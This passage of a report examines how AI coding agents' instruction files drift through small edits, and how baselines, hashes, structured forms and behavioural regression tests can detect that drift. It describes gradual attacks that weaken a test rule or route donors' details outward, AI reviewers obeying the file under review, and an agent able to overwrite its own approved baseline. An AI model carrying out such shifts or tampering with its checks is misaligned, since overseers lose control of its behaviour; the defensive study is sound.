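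The team had also reread every instruction in the prompt. One had told Claude always to check its work after changing the part of a program that users see. The developers found this too strict for trivial edits and softened it to ask for a check after "larger changes". Wu then questioned the new wording because it leaves open what counts as large. The invented project's second edit, from "the full test suite" to "the relevant tests", made the same kind of change, but Anthropic's team was reading the whole prompt and knew that it was giving the model more discretion.

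Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the resulting prompt was more than 80% shorter for the newest models, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Shorter instructions can be better, as Anthropic had found the system prompt, skill files and user requests contradicting each other within a single request, for example about whether to write comments in code. But the length limit had also passed its first evaluations. Some of the older rules were there to prevent rare disasters such as deleted files, and a coding test might never include a situation where one of those rules mattered.

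### Which checks would have helped

The table gives a rough judgement of how three simple checks would have fared.

| Incident | A second approver | Comparing the instructions with an older version | Testing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Unlikely, since OpenAI launched despite testers' doubts | No, the fault was in the model | Yes, with a test for sycophancy |
| Grok, May 2025 | Yes, if the system enforced it | Yes, if it happened before the prompt went live | Yes, with almost any question |
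| Grok, July 2025 | Unclear | Only with the full text that Grok received | Yes, with hostile threads |
| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | Unlikely, since the line looked sensible | Unlikely, since the team knew about the line | Yes, with the broader evaluations |

Testing behaviour works best for catching these shifts, but the right test is easy to choose in hindsight. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran many tests, but those tests did not measure what got worse.

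The GPT-4o and length-limit incidents involved changes that looked harmless but, according to the companies, did damage in combination. In the case of the May edit to Grok, somebody bypassed review. None of these incidents was a salami attack, so they provide no evidence about how well a company would detect one.

The prompt is not always the cause when an agent seems worse. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex was declining, and OpenAI spent a week investigating. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team tested two months of prompt changes and concluded that they had not contributed. The team also compared the exact text that reached the model across several months of versions and found only two extra line breaks, which made no difference.

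The team blamed "a combination of shifts in behavior over time" and several smaller faults rather than a single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Longer conversations were also being summarised more often to fit the model's limits, and accuracy fell with each summary. Reviewing the instructions would not have revealed these faults.

By then, Tibo and colleagues were sorting through more than 100 reports a day. According to InfoQ, an independent analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, published by Stella Laurenzo, showed the agent moving from reading first towards editing first. A team of five with its own AGENTS.md doesn't have that many users, and usually nobody on it keeps such records. If its agent runs unattended, the team may not see the first sign of trouble until several tasks later, as a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ warned.

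## How instruction files change in public repositories

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic found their mistakes partly because so many people were using their products. Most instruction files don't have that many users, but many are in public repositories, where anyone can read the earlier versions. Researchers have begun to count and describe the edits to these files. Their results matter for detection because a check can pick out a harmful series of edits only if the series differs in some way from ordinary maintenance.

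None of the studies below measured cumulative shifts. In *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) write that the evolution of instruction files is poorly understood, and they plan to sort more than 10,000 commits by purpose.

### How often people edit the files

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues drew their 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories in which AI coding agents had submitted pull requests. They kept only repositories with at least five GitHub stars, a kind of user bookmark, and looked in the top-level folder for CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and the equivalent file for GitHub Copilot. The median update to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for all three kinds of file. The median gap between edits was about a day for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md and three days for Copilot's file. But people edit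 in bursts, so a file that changes twice in two days may then stay the same for a long time.

The largest collection is *GHAgentFiles*, by Cardoen, Mens and Decan. They searched 165,281 active GitHub repositories, each at least a year old and with at least 300 commits, and found agent files in about one in six. The collection holds 401,873 versions of these files up to July 2026, including 239,240 of general instruction files such as AGENTS.md and 145,050 of skill files. The rest are instructions for specialised helper agents. All three researchers checked a random sample of 666 files, and none of them judged any file to be something other than instructions for an agent. A general instruction file has 3.3 versions on average, including the first. The collection follows only one line of each project's history, so it can miss intermediate changes within a branch, and it doesn't include reviews.

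Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sampled 1,000 repositories, half with more stars than the median and half with fewer. They also studied the change history of 448 files, 40.4% of which had only one recorded modification. The history came from a database of pull requests submitted by AI agents, including some unmerged ones, so it leaves out edits that people made themselves. The low number of recorded changes therefore doesn't show that people neglect the files.

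In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the rule files of AI-based code editors such as Cursor. They selected 83 projects described as programmed entirely or mostly by AI. Many of these projects were by one person or a small team.

| Study | Files with a history | Edits counted | Files with more than one recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 2,303 | All commits to the file | 59% to 67%, depending on the agent |
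| Cai and colleagues | 325 | Commits to the main branch until October 2025 | 36% |
| Shanto and colleagues | 448 | Pull requests submitted by AI agents | About 60% |

People often edit instructions alongside other work. Shanto and colleagues classified 65.2% of CLAUDE.md modifications as planned changes made in the same pull request as code changes. For AGENTS.md, 52.5% of modifications were separate updates with no obvious trigger. For Copilot's instruction file, 48.2% came within two weeks of an agent's pull request that had failed or drawn heavy criticism. The timing suggests why people made these edits but doesn't prove it.

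For every format, the median file in this history had one author, so the invented project, in which four people each edited the same rule, may be unusual. A sole author has seen all the changes but may be the least likely person to question them.

### What people add and remove

Cai and colleagues split their files into 7,310 rules and tracked each one. They found 1,540 changes, not counting changes to punctuation and spacing. Most were additions, and 296 (19%) were deletions. People correcting an agent's mistake also usually added a new rule and left the old one unchanged. A file that grows this way can accumulate contradictory rules.

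Security rules seemed to be an exception. They rarely changed, but 61.9% of the changes were deletions. The paper's percentages work out to only 13 deletions out of 21 changes, and one person removing one section could account for all 13. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers replace vague security rules with automated scanners because models follow the rules poorly, but they didn't test this explanation.

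Shanto and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with 116 security headings added and 18 removed. They counted headings, so they would have missed a rule deleted from a section that kept its heading. They also don't appear to have excluded pull requests that created a file, in which every heading counts as an addition. Neither study settles whether projects tend to lose their security rules over time.

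Many instruction files have no security rules for an edit to remove. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found security instructions in 14.5% of the 332 CLAUDE.md files they labelled by hand, counting any file with at least one such line. Shanto and colleagues found them in 29.9% of 1,107 CLAUDE.md files, using a category that also covered secrets such as passwords. In a file with no security rules, a shift towards unsafe behaviour would probably come from new permissions, which look like the file's normal growth.

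The record often doesn't show why a rule changed. Cai and colleagues used three language models to classify whether the diff, the commit message and the list of other changed files made the reason clear. All three classified the reason as clear for 504 of the 1,540 changes. More than half of those 504 either extended the instructions to new parts of the project or gave the agent background information, and only 6% corrected the agent's mistakes. Yet 78% of the 99 developers they surveyed said they changed rules to correct mistakes. Cai and colleagues think frustrating errors are more memorable. Developers may also often fix an error without writing down that they did.

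Deletions were the least well explained changes. The paper's figures imply that only 26 of the 296 deletions (9%) had a clear reason, compared with 38% of the other changes. Part of the gap arose because the researchers told the models to be strict about unexplained deletions. Still, someone who rereads a file a year later will often be unable to find out why a rule was deleted. A project could require a sentence of explanation for every deleted rule. This would take little effort but wouldn't always help, as with "remove duplicate" in the invented project.

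### Why size and frequency reveal little

The four edits that removed the invented project's test rule would not stand out in these statistics. No edit added or removed more than 15 words, and all four together added 37, fewer than the median update to a CLAUDE.md file. A check for large edits would miss all four while constantly flagging ordinary maintenance.

An alarm for frequent edits would work no better. Edits normally come in bursts, so several in a week are little evidence of a problem, and someone deliberately shifting the instructions could avoid the alarm by waiting between edits.

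Most files have too little history for a running total such as a cusum. The earlier example needed eleven readings to set off the alarm, but the average general instruction file in the collection by Cardoen and colleagues has only 3.3 versions. A running total might suit the minority of files that people edit constantly, but for the rest it would be simpler to reread the whole file.

A file can also change much more than its length suggests. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined the instructions and tool descriptions built into five coding agents. Across the releases it studied, the agents' makers added 306,176 characters and removed 263,685, a net gain of only 42,491. When the text changed between releases, the median edit affected 0.6% to 2.0% of it, depending on the agent. But for each agent, 5 to 10 releases accounted for half of all edited text. An alarm for large edits could at least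 direct reviewers to those releases.

The type of edit is more informative than its size. In Cai and colleagues' data, deletions were about a fifth of all changes, so a project could review every deleted rule a second time without much extra work. That would have drawn attention to the final edit to the test rule, but not to the charity's three edits, which only added text.

Instruction files in the same repository can also give different guidance. Among the more popular repositories that had instruction files, Shanto and colleagues found that 42.2% had more than one format. They compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject and found that 16.1% gave different guidance, though none were directly contradictory. In Dawarich, an open-source app that records users' location history, AGENTS.md specified one tool for checking JavaScript formatting and CLAUDE.md specified another. A reviewer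 who saw only the diff of one file would miss this. Such differences can be deliberate, and half the pairs applied to different parts of a project, so a mismatch is worth asking about but doesn't by itself indicate drift.

Cardoen and colleagues stored the full text of every version they collected, so researchers could use it to get better evidence on drift. They could take files with many versions, show people the first and latest ones side by side, and ask whether they would have approved the whole change at once. This would give a first estimate of how often ordinary maintenance produces a cumulative shift.

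### Whether anyone reviews the edits

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* provides the most direct evidence. It covers 2,870 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars, and each pull request had at least one comment from someone or something other than the person or tool that opened it. The researchers read the comments and recorded whether any raised a concern about the change to the instructions.

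| What reviewers wrote | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No comment from a human or AI reviewer | 721 (25%) |
| Comments, but none about the instruction file | 949 (33%) |
| Comments about the instruction file, but no concerns | 408 (14%) |
| At least one concern about the instruction file | 792 (28%) |

In the second group, reviewers commented only on parts of the pull request other than the instruction file. Counting only whether a pull request received a review would miss this gap. Of all the pull requests, 69% also changed other files, typically four.

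The share of edits that nobody examines could be higher than the table suggests, because the study left out changes saved directly without a pull request and pull requests with no outside comments, which probably get the least scrutiny. It could also be lower, because the table only shows how often reviewers wrote down a concern. A reviewer who reads a good edit carefully and approves it without comment leaves the same record as one who never opened the file.

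Most of these pull requests also added instructions without changing existing ones, and 72% of the instruction files in them were new. Reviewers rarely raised concerns, even though the diff of a new file shows its whole text. The study provides less evidence about later edits to an established file, the kind that produce a cumulative shift.

AI helped write at least a third of the pull requests, and AI reviewers commented on 35%. In 148 cases, AI helped write the change and was its only reviewer. AI reviewers mostly commented on formatting, broken links and inconsistencies. Human reviewers most often pointed out that something was missing, and they were much more likely than AI reviewers to question whether a rule should exist at all. These human comments would help most in catching the gradual disappearance of a test rule.

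To find out whether AI reviewers could do better when asked, the researchers had three coding agents review 446 of the pull requests with access to the full repositories. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 valid concerns about these pull requests. The best agent raised 75 of them (3.9%), the worst raised 25 (1.3%), and the three combined raised only 6.9%. Extra context had helped Anthropic's automated reviewer find the caching bug, but access to the full repository was not enough here.

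The agents got no credit for valid concerns that the humans had missed. A second human might also have raised few of the first one's points, so 3.9% is hard to judge without knowing how often two humans raise the same points. Each agent had only one attempt, and newer models may do better.

In several cases, an agent followed the rules in the file it was supposed to be judging. A project that uses an AI reviewer should therefore run it with instructions from the approved baseline and give it the proposed version only as text to examine.

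Weak review extends beyond instruction files. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 69.9% of 9,616 pull requests written by agents had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. It also cautions that maintainers may read a change without leaving a trace. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 79% of agents' pull requests in one large dataset, and 49% in another, went through without any outside comment or review. This could be partly because trusted maintainers use agents to speed up their own work. But even among contributors without special privileges, 82.7% of human-written pull requests received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of those written by agents.

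Some reviewers do consider what the agent would do with the new text, which is more useful than checking whether the text is well written. In one project, a reviewer noticed that a new permission would let the agent print any file, including one that held passwords. In another, a reviewer asked whether the project wanted agents to use a certain feature at all.

### Known tampering

Security companies Cisco and Forever Security published reports of tampering with agents' instructions and memory, in March 2026 and October respectively. Both reports concerned single planted texts, so they show that these files are worth protecting but are not examples of a cumulative shift.

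OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns about gradual change. Its 2025 guide to threats against AI agents includes a scenario in which an attacker adds small sub-goals to an agent's plan until the agent drifts from its original purpose. Its later list of the top ten risks for agents covers a similar drift, in which slightly misleading information builds up in an agent's long-term memory. These scenarios help people plan defences, but they don't show how often such attacks happen.

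As of December 2026, there is no known public case of someone deliberately shifting an agent's instructions through a slow series of edits. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a successful series would look like routine maintenance. Attackers may also have had little reason to split a harmful change into small steps, because doing so helps only if someone would have stopped the change as a single edit, and in many projects nobody appears to be checking.

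## Comparing the whole file with an approved version

A team that has never reviewed its edits can still check their cumulative effect by comparing the agent's current instructions with an approved baseline instead of with the previous version. This is called *whole-state comparison*.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Somebody reads everything the agent loads as instructions, approves it and stores a copy as the baseline.
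2. Whenever someone proposes an edit, the reviewer looks at the usual diff and at a second one, between the baseline and the proposed version.
3. Every few months, somebody reads the complete current text and asks whether they would approve it if it were new.

In the invented project, comparing the file with the baseline would have shown the fourth reviewer that the original test rule was gone and nothing had replaced it. It would have helped less with the second edit, whose vaguer wording was already visible in the ordinary diff. In the charity's case, the reviewer of the third edit would have seen all three new rules together, but would still have had to notice that their combined effect was to send donors' details to an outside firm.

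The third step is necessary because a diff leaves out most of the unchanged text. If the charity's baseline had already told the agent to save drafts in a shared folder, that rule might not have appeared in either diff. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) looked for such clashes by having language models read the complete system prompts of three coding agents. One part of Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt required the agent to always use a to-do list tool, but the parts about commits and pull requests prohibited it. Mason thinks these parts were written by different teams or at different times. A closer analysis of the same prompt found 21 contradictions, overlaps and similar problems, and a simple program could have detected 20 of them.

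Reviewers still need the baseline even when they read the whole file. The last version in the invented project contains no contradictions, so someone who had never seen the test rule might well approve a file that lacks it.

### Servers, medical devices and the AI Act

Administrators of large computer systems already work this way. They write down how each server should be set up, and software regularly compares the actual settings with that description. They call any difference "configuration drift", however many small changes produced it. Debian now requires reproducible builds for new packages, which means that a rebuilt program must match the published one. Servers and rebuilt programs should match their references exactly, but an instruction file is supposed to change, so somebody has to judge which differences matter.

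US regulation of medical devices is a closer precedent because it allows for legitimate change. Before selling certain devices, a manufacturer must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a notification called a 510(k) and wait for clearance. It can then make minor changes without sending another. But an archived FDA page tells manufacturers that, for every change, "the device they should compare it to is their most recently cleared device". After nine minor changes, a manufacturer should therefore compare the tenth version with the cleared device, not with the ninth. *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a summary of the 2017 guidance by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, adds that manufacturers should assess multiple changes both separately and together.

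According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA's draft guidance on software said that a change made only to return a device to its last cleared specifications would most likely not need a new 510(k). A project could similarly let anyone restore a baseline rule quickly, but require more scrutiny for an edit that weakens one.

The FDA's baseline moves whenever the agency clears a new version, so a device could still change a great deal over several clearances. The guidance describes a procedure but gives no data on how many harmful series of changes it has stopped. A manufacturer can measure a device's dimensions or test its materials, but it is harder to measure or test a sentence in an agent's instructions.

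The EU's AI Act similarly defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system, after it goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The original assessment is therefore the baseline, and it can list in advance the changes that don't need a new assessment.

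It is less clear how this applies to an agent whose behaviour changes gradually. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Nannini, Smith and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if its provider can't trace how its behaviour has drifted. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. These rules will cover an agent that screens job applicants, for example, but not a typical coding agent with an AGENTS.md file.

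### Hashes, text diffs and meaning

A project can compare its instructions with the baseline in several ways. The simplest is to compare their *hashes*, short strings of characters that a program computes from each text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a different one, so this shows only whether the text has changed. A text diff shows which words changed. Comparing the meanings shows what the change allows, requires or forbids.

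| What happened since the baseline | Hash | Text diff | Comparison of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed only the line breaks | Different | Many changed lines | No difference |
| Someone deleted the test rule | Different | One deleted line | The agent no longer has to run the tests |
| Someone moved the test rule to "Pull requests" | Different | A deletion and an identical addition | The rule may now cover less work |
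| The company behind the agent replaced the model | Same | No difference | No difference, though the agent may act differently |

A hash is most useful for checking that the agent is running the text people approved. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends a registry that stores a hash of each approved system prompt. Each time the agent starts a task, a program compares the running prompt's hash with the registered one and suspends the agent if they differ. Such a check could have prevented the Grok incidents of May and July 2025 if the hash had covered the complete text the model received. The method suits stable text better than memory files, which an agent may rewrite several times a day.

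*KYA* (2026) describes a system that computes a hash from 18 settings that affect an agent's policy, including its system prompt, tools, model and level of access. If the hash changes, the system produces a diff of the settings and submits it for human review. It isn't designed to detect changes that a company makes inside a model, or changes in the tools and documents the agent uses.

Such changes are common enough to matter. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers. In all ten rounds from day 22 onward, the same seven tools gave answers that had drifted from the originals, although every server kept its original version number. Some of this drift was normal, since one of the tools reported current conditions, but a hash of a project's own files would not have detected any of it.

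Reformatting can make a text diff mark a whole page as changed. Mason's program avoids this by splitting a prompt into headings, paragraphs and list items and labelling each as added, removed, modified or moved. A "moved" label on the third edit to the test rule might have prompted the reviewer to ask how the new heading affected the sentence.

Researchers have only begun to test comparisons of meaning. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) contains 1,000 pairs of policy directives, mainly about AI policy in China, and labels each pair by the second directive's effect on the first, such as reversing it. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tests programs that look for outdated skill files. Unusually, it also includes edits that change the text without breaking anything, to check for false alarms. However, it concentrates on concrete details such as web addresses and software versions,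 and a program that detects an outdated address may still miss a change from "must" to "should".

### Noticing what is missing

A language model asked to compare the meaning of the two versions may overlook the deletions that a reviewer most needs to see. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. It scored the answers by F1, which falls both when a model overlooks a missing line and when it reports one that is still there. On changes to program code, the best model scored 40%. Three of the models looked for added lines instead, and all scored at least 86% on code.

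Those models are now old, but the weakness remained in August 2026. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on medical notes. Each judge read a consultation transcript and scored two versions of the doctor's note, one with an error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's setup. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

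Rewording the request didn't solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more. The better of two such methods found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Both methods failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note in different words. This is worrying for instruction files because, after someone deletes the rule about running tests, the line about noting which tests passed could lead a model to conclude that the file still covers testing.

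For most files, a project can avoid the problem by using an ordinary diff program to find the deletions, which it does without error, and people or a model only to judge them. This doesn't work after a complete rewrite, when nearly every line is different. When Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80%, for example, a text diff would have been of little use. A reviewer could instead turn each baseline rule into a question, such as "Does the agent still have to run the full test suite before it finishes?", and look for the answer in the new text. People may also be better than models at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

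### Replacing prose with fields

Comparing meaning is much easier if the important instructions are not in prose. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) uses a structured form to describe an agent. "BOM" stands for "bill of materials", an inventory of what a product contains. The form's typed fields record which tools the agent has, what it may do with them, how much it may do alone, what it remembers, which actions need human approval and what it logs. A program can compare two versions of the form field by field, so clever wording can't hide a change such as "approval before sending email" going from "yes" to "no".

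Dutta and Moharir filled in the form for 13 open-source agents and applied up to three random changes to each, such as adding a tool, removing an approval or turning off a log. Their program detected all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each.

That result is unsurprising, because a program that compares fields can hardly miss a changed field. It also applies only to changes that the form can represent, as Dutta and Moharir acknowledge. The form stores a prompt as a hash, so each of the four edits to the test rule would have appeared only as a changed prompt. The charity's third edit might have appeared as a new external recipient, but only if whoever edited the instructions had also updated the form. An inaccurate form could also make a reviewer less careful.

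The approach therefore suits permissions better than general instructions. Where software enforces a permission, a project can also fill in the field from the software's settings, so nobody has to remember to update it.

### Six weeks in one repository

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) tested whole-file checks on a real set of instructions from a personal repository of job applications, language notes and paperwork. Three AI tools edited the repository daily under a shared AGENTS.md, and the study followed it for six weeks.

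The most common problem was documentation drift, in which a sentence becomes false because something it describes has changed. Unlike a cumulative shift, drift can happen without any edit to the sentence itself. But it is hard to find for a similar reason: the diff that makes a sentence false usually doesn't contain that sentence.

Once a month, an AI agent read the documentation and compared it with the other files and the edit history. To test this audit, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi took an earlier version with 47 known stale statements and ran the audit three times with each of three models. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found about half of the stale statements in a single run and 30 of the 47 in three runs combined. All nine runs missed the same 12. These results may overstate how well the audits work, because an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47.

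At least 93% of the findings in every run were correct, so a problem that an audit reports is probably real, but a clean report means little. The audits were better at finding contradictions than losses. Between them, the nine runs found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but just 2 of the 5 that a reader would need the history to recognise as stale. The deletion of a test rule would usually be visible only in the history too, because no current file would contradict the rule's absence. A baseline would show the deletion without anyone having to search the history.

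A check written as code did better on a narrower task. Agents that added a skill file often forgot to update the number of skills stated elsewhere. In a replay without the check, the agents forgot in all three runs. With the check, a program counted the skill files and blocked the change until the numbers matched. Both runs that finished the task got the numbers right, and in a third the agent declined the task because of an unrelated rule. Five completed runs are too few to establish how reliable the check is, though a program that counts files is unlikely to miscount.

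A project could protect its test rule in the same way, with a program that blocks any edit that removes or rewords the rule until the file's owner agrees. The first of the four edits, the sensible exception for documentation, would then have needed deliberate approval. But the program would protect only the rules someone had thought to list, and it wouldn't detect a new sentence elsewhere that told the agent to skip the tests when time was short.

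The study also shows why the baseline has to include every file the agent reads. After AGENTS.md reached 3,543 words, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi limited its length, and by the end of the study it was down to 1,435 words. But many rules had moved into skill files and other rule files, and the total rule text tripled over the six weeks. Someone who compared only AGENTS.md with its longest version would have concluded that the agents had far fewer rules.

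Reading several files together takes more than one pass. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) had AI agents repeatedly check eight instruction files totaling 7,152 lines. The agents found 51 inconsistencies over nine rounds, only 15 of them in the first. Fourteen of the 51 involved more than one file. Some of the later inconsistencies may have come from repairs made between rounds, and the checks also improved over time. Calboreanu recommends stopping only after two rounds in a row find nothing.

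### Reading a long history is a different task

A project could give an AI reviewer the complete history of edits, instead of keeping a baseline, and ask whether the edits add up to something harmful. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) found that splitting a harmful code change into several pull requests altered AI reviewers' detection rates by at most five percentage points, but showing the reviewers a long run of changes at once cut detection to between 16% and 22%. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that one AI reviewer caught 90% of harmful code changes when it saw a reduced view and 80% when it saw the full history.

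These results don't count against comparing the whole file with the approved version, because that comparison shows the reviewer only the total change. A reviewer reading a long history has to work out the total from every intermediate wording, including edits that someone later reversed. Neither study tested a whole-file comparison on instruction files.

They give some reason for caution. If AI reviewers do about as well with the pieces of a harmful change as with the whole, combining the pieces may help them less than expected. If the baseline is so old that the comparison contains a hundred unrelated changes, those changes may distract a reviewer as much as a long history would. People reviewing a short file in English may not have the same difficulty, but nobody has measured that.

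### Who may approve a new baseline

Anyone who can replace the baseline can hide a shift, because the next comparison will start from the shifted version. By 2024, Jia Tan could have approved a new baseline for xz Utils without asking anybody. An agent that can edit the folder holding the baseline could also replace the baseline, perhaps while tidying up. A project should keep the baseline where the agent can't write to it, and have someone other than the main editor approve a new one.

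Under the medical device rules, a manufacturer judges for itself whether a change is large enough to need a new submission, but only the FDA can clear the new version. Similarly, a project could let any maintainer merge an ordinary edit and let only one or two named people approve a baseline. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, agents could add log entries freely but needed the owner's explicit approval to edit a rule, skill or check.

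Old baselines should also remain available so that a reviewer can compare the current file with the first baseline as well as the latest. *KYA* stores its snapshots in a record that people can add to but not rewrite. *Recursive Governance* recommends a tamper-evident log of the agent's activity that a risk team can read without going through the people who run the agent.

The typical instruction file in Shanto and colleagues' data had a single author, so many projects have nobody to share the work. When approving a baseline, a sole author can at least list the rules that must not get weaker. Months later, checking the file against that list is easier than remembering why each rule was there.

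Whoever approves a new baseline has to read all of it. If they read only the differences from the old one, they are repeating per-change review with a larger diff.

### When too much has changed

Ordinary maintenance can quickly make a comparison with the approved version useless. Nine updates of median size would double the length of a typical CLAUDE.md file if nobody removed anything. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 repositories in which instruction files grew by 226% on average over their lifetimes. After that much growth, most of the file would appear in the diff as new text.

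For a typical file, the remedy is to stop comparing, reread the whole text and approve it as a new baseline. This works less well for Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt or Calboreanu's 7,152 lines of instructions, because even a patient reader will start to skim.

Sorting the differences would help with long files. A reviewer could look first at rules that someone deleted or weakened, then at new permissions, and then at everything else. The test rule would be in the first group and the charity's three edits in the second. A project could also borrow from the AI Act and list the changes it expects when it approves a baseline. New build commands and updated file names, for example, could then be reviewed last. The list of expected changes should be narrow, because someone trying to change the agent's behavior unnoticed would try to make every edit look like an expected one.

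Some differences, including some deletions, will be improvements. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old failures with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and in three of the four tasks it completed, the failure didn't occur even without the fix added to prevent it. Only one of the three directly tested whether a written rule was still necessary, and each had only three runs without the fix. Still, a reviewer who restores every missing rule may be guarding against mistakes the agent no longer makes. The comparison shows which rules are missing, but the reviewer has to run the agent without them to find out whether it still needs them.

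## Testing behaviour before and after the edits

A *behavioural regression test* runs the same tasks under two versions of the instructions to see whether the agent acts differently. To detect a cumulative shift, a team would compare the approved baseline with the current text. The test can reveal a combined effect that every reader missed, because nobody has to work out in advance how the edits interact.

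### The procedure

1. Choose a set of tasks, write down what counts as success in each, and decide how large a drop would matter. Do this before anyone sees a result.
2. Fix everything except the instructions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists the model version and its settings, the tools and permissions, the state of the project's files, and the software that runs and grades the tasks.
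3. Run each task several times under each version, because an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time.
4. Grade every result in the same way, preferably without telling the grader which version produced it.
5. Compare the versions task by task and calculate whether chance could explain the difference.

People often skip the repeated runs because they cost money. In one of Jarmak's experiments, one set-up led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks because of a single task on which it was 0.3 ahead. After three runs of each, the lead had shrunk to 0.0035 and there was no difference on that task.

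Grading can also be wrong. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, tested agents on spreadsheet tasks and rechecked 663 failed results that contained a formula. In 226 of them, the formula was correct but the grading program couldn't calculate it. An edit that led an agent to use newer spreadsheet functions could therefore appear to make the agent less skilled.

### How many runs are enough

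Suppose an agent passes 90% of its tasks under the baseline. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs needed under each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of the chosen size.

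| Drop from 90% | Runs under each version |
|---|---|
| 1 point | About 14,700 |
| 3 points | About 1,770 |
| 5 points | About 680 |
| 10 points | About 200 |

Halving the drop to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, which makes a fixed baseline very valuable. If five edits in a row each caused a one-point drop, testing every edit against the version before it would take about 171,000 runs, or 105,000 if the team reused each version's results in the next comparison. Testing the final version against the baseline would take fewer than 1,400.

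With only 680 runs per version, a team would detect any one of those one-point losses about 9% of the time. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, twenty independent tests would give at least one 64% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, includes standard corrections for this, but they make each test stricter, so it needs even more runs to detect the same loss.

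The cost per run varies widely. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts a complex task on a leading model at $5 to $15 a run, so the comparison with the baseline would cost roughly $7,000 to $20,000. But Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, or about three cents each.

Bhardwaj also checks the evidence as results arrive and stops once it is strong enough either way, which cut the number of runs by 78%. The saving is smallest when the true drop lies between zero and the size the team wants to detect. If the money runs out before the evidence is clear, the verdict is "inconclusive", so a team can't pass an edit by testing it too little.

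A more specific measurement can reduce the number of runs further. In the invented project that lost its test rule, the team should check the agent's logs to see whether it ran the full test suite, because the agent might go on writing code that works and the overall pass rate could barely change. If the share of tasks with a full test run fell from 95% to 50%, the formula would give only about a dozen runs under each version. The formula is rough for such small numbers, so twenty or thirty would be safer, which is still manageable for a small team.

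### Paired tasks and repeated runs

The formula assumes that the runs under one version are independent of the runs under the other. In practice, testers give both versions the same tasks, which is called a paired design. A task that is too hard under both versions then provides no evidence about the edits and drops out of the comparison. For pass-or-fail results, McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that went from pass to fail with the number that went from fail to pass.

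Suppose the pass rate falls from 90% to 85% because 7% of tasks change from passing to failing and 2% change from failing to passing. About 270 paired tasks would be enough to detect this, instead of 680. For a one-point drop in which 5% of tasks start failing and 4% start passing, the number needed falls from 14,700 to about 7,000. Pairing helps less when an agent is erratic, because many tasks then change result by chance.

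Running the same task again is a poor substitute for adding a new one. If a team ran each of twenty tasks 34 times, it would have 680 results per version, but a single task going from always passing to always failing would still lower the score by five percentage points. That drop would reflect a real change on that task, but it would be weak evidence about the rest of the agent's work.

In a 198-question example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), answering each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, 1,980 different questions answered once each would lower it to about 4.2 points. Miller also found that, on a reading test with several questions about each passage, treating those questions as independent made the margin of error look a third of its actual size.

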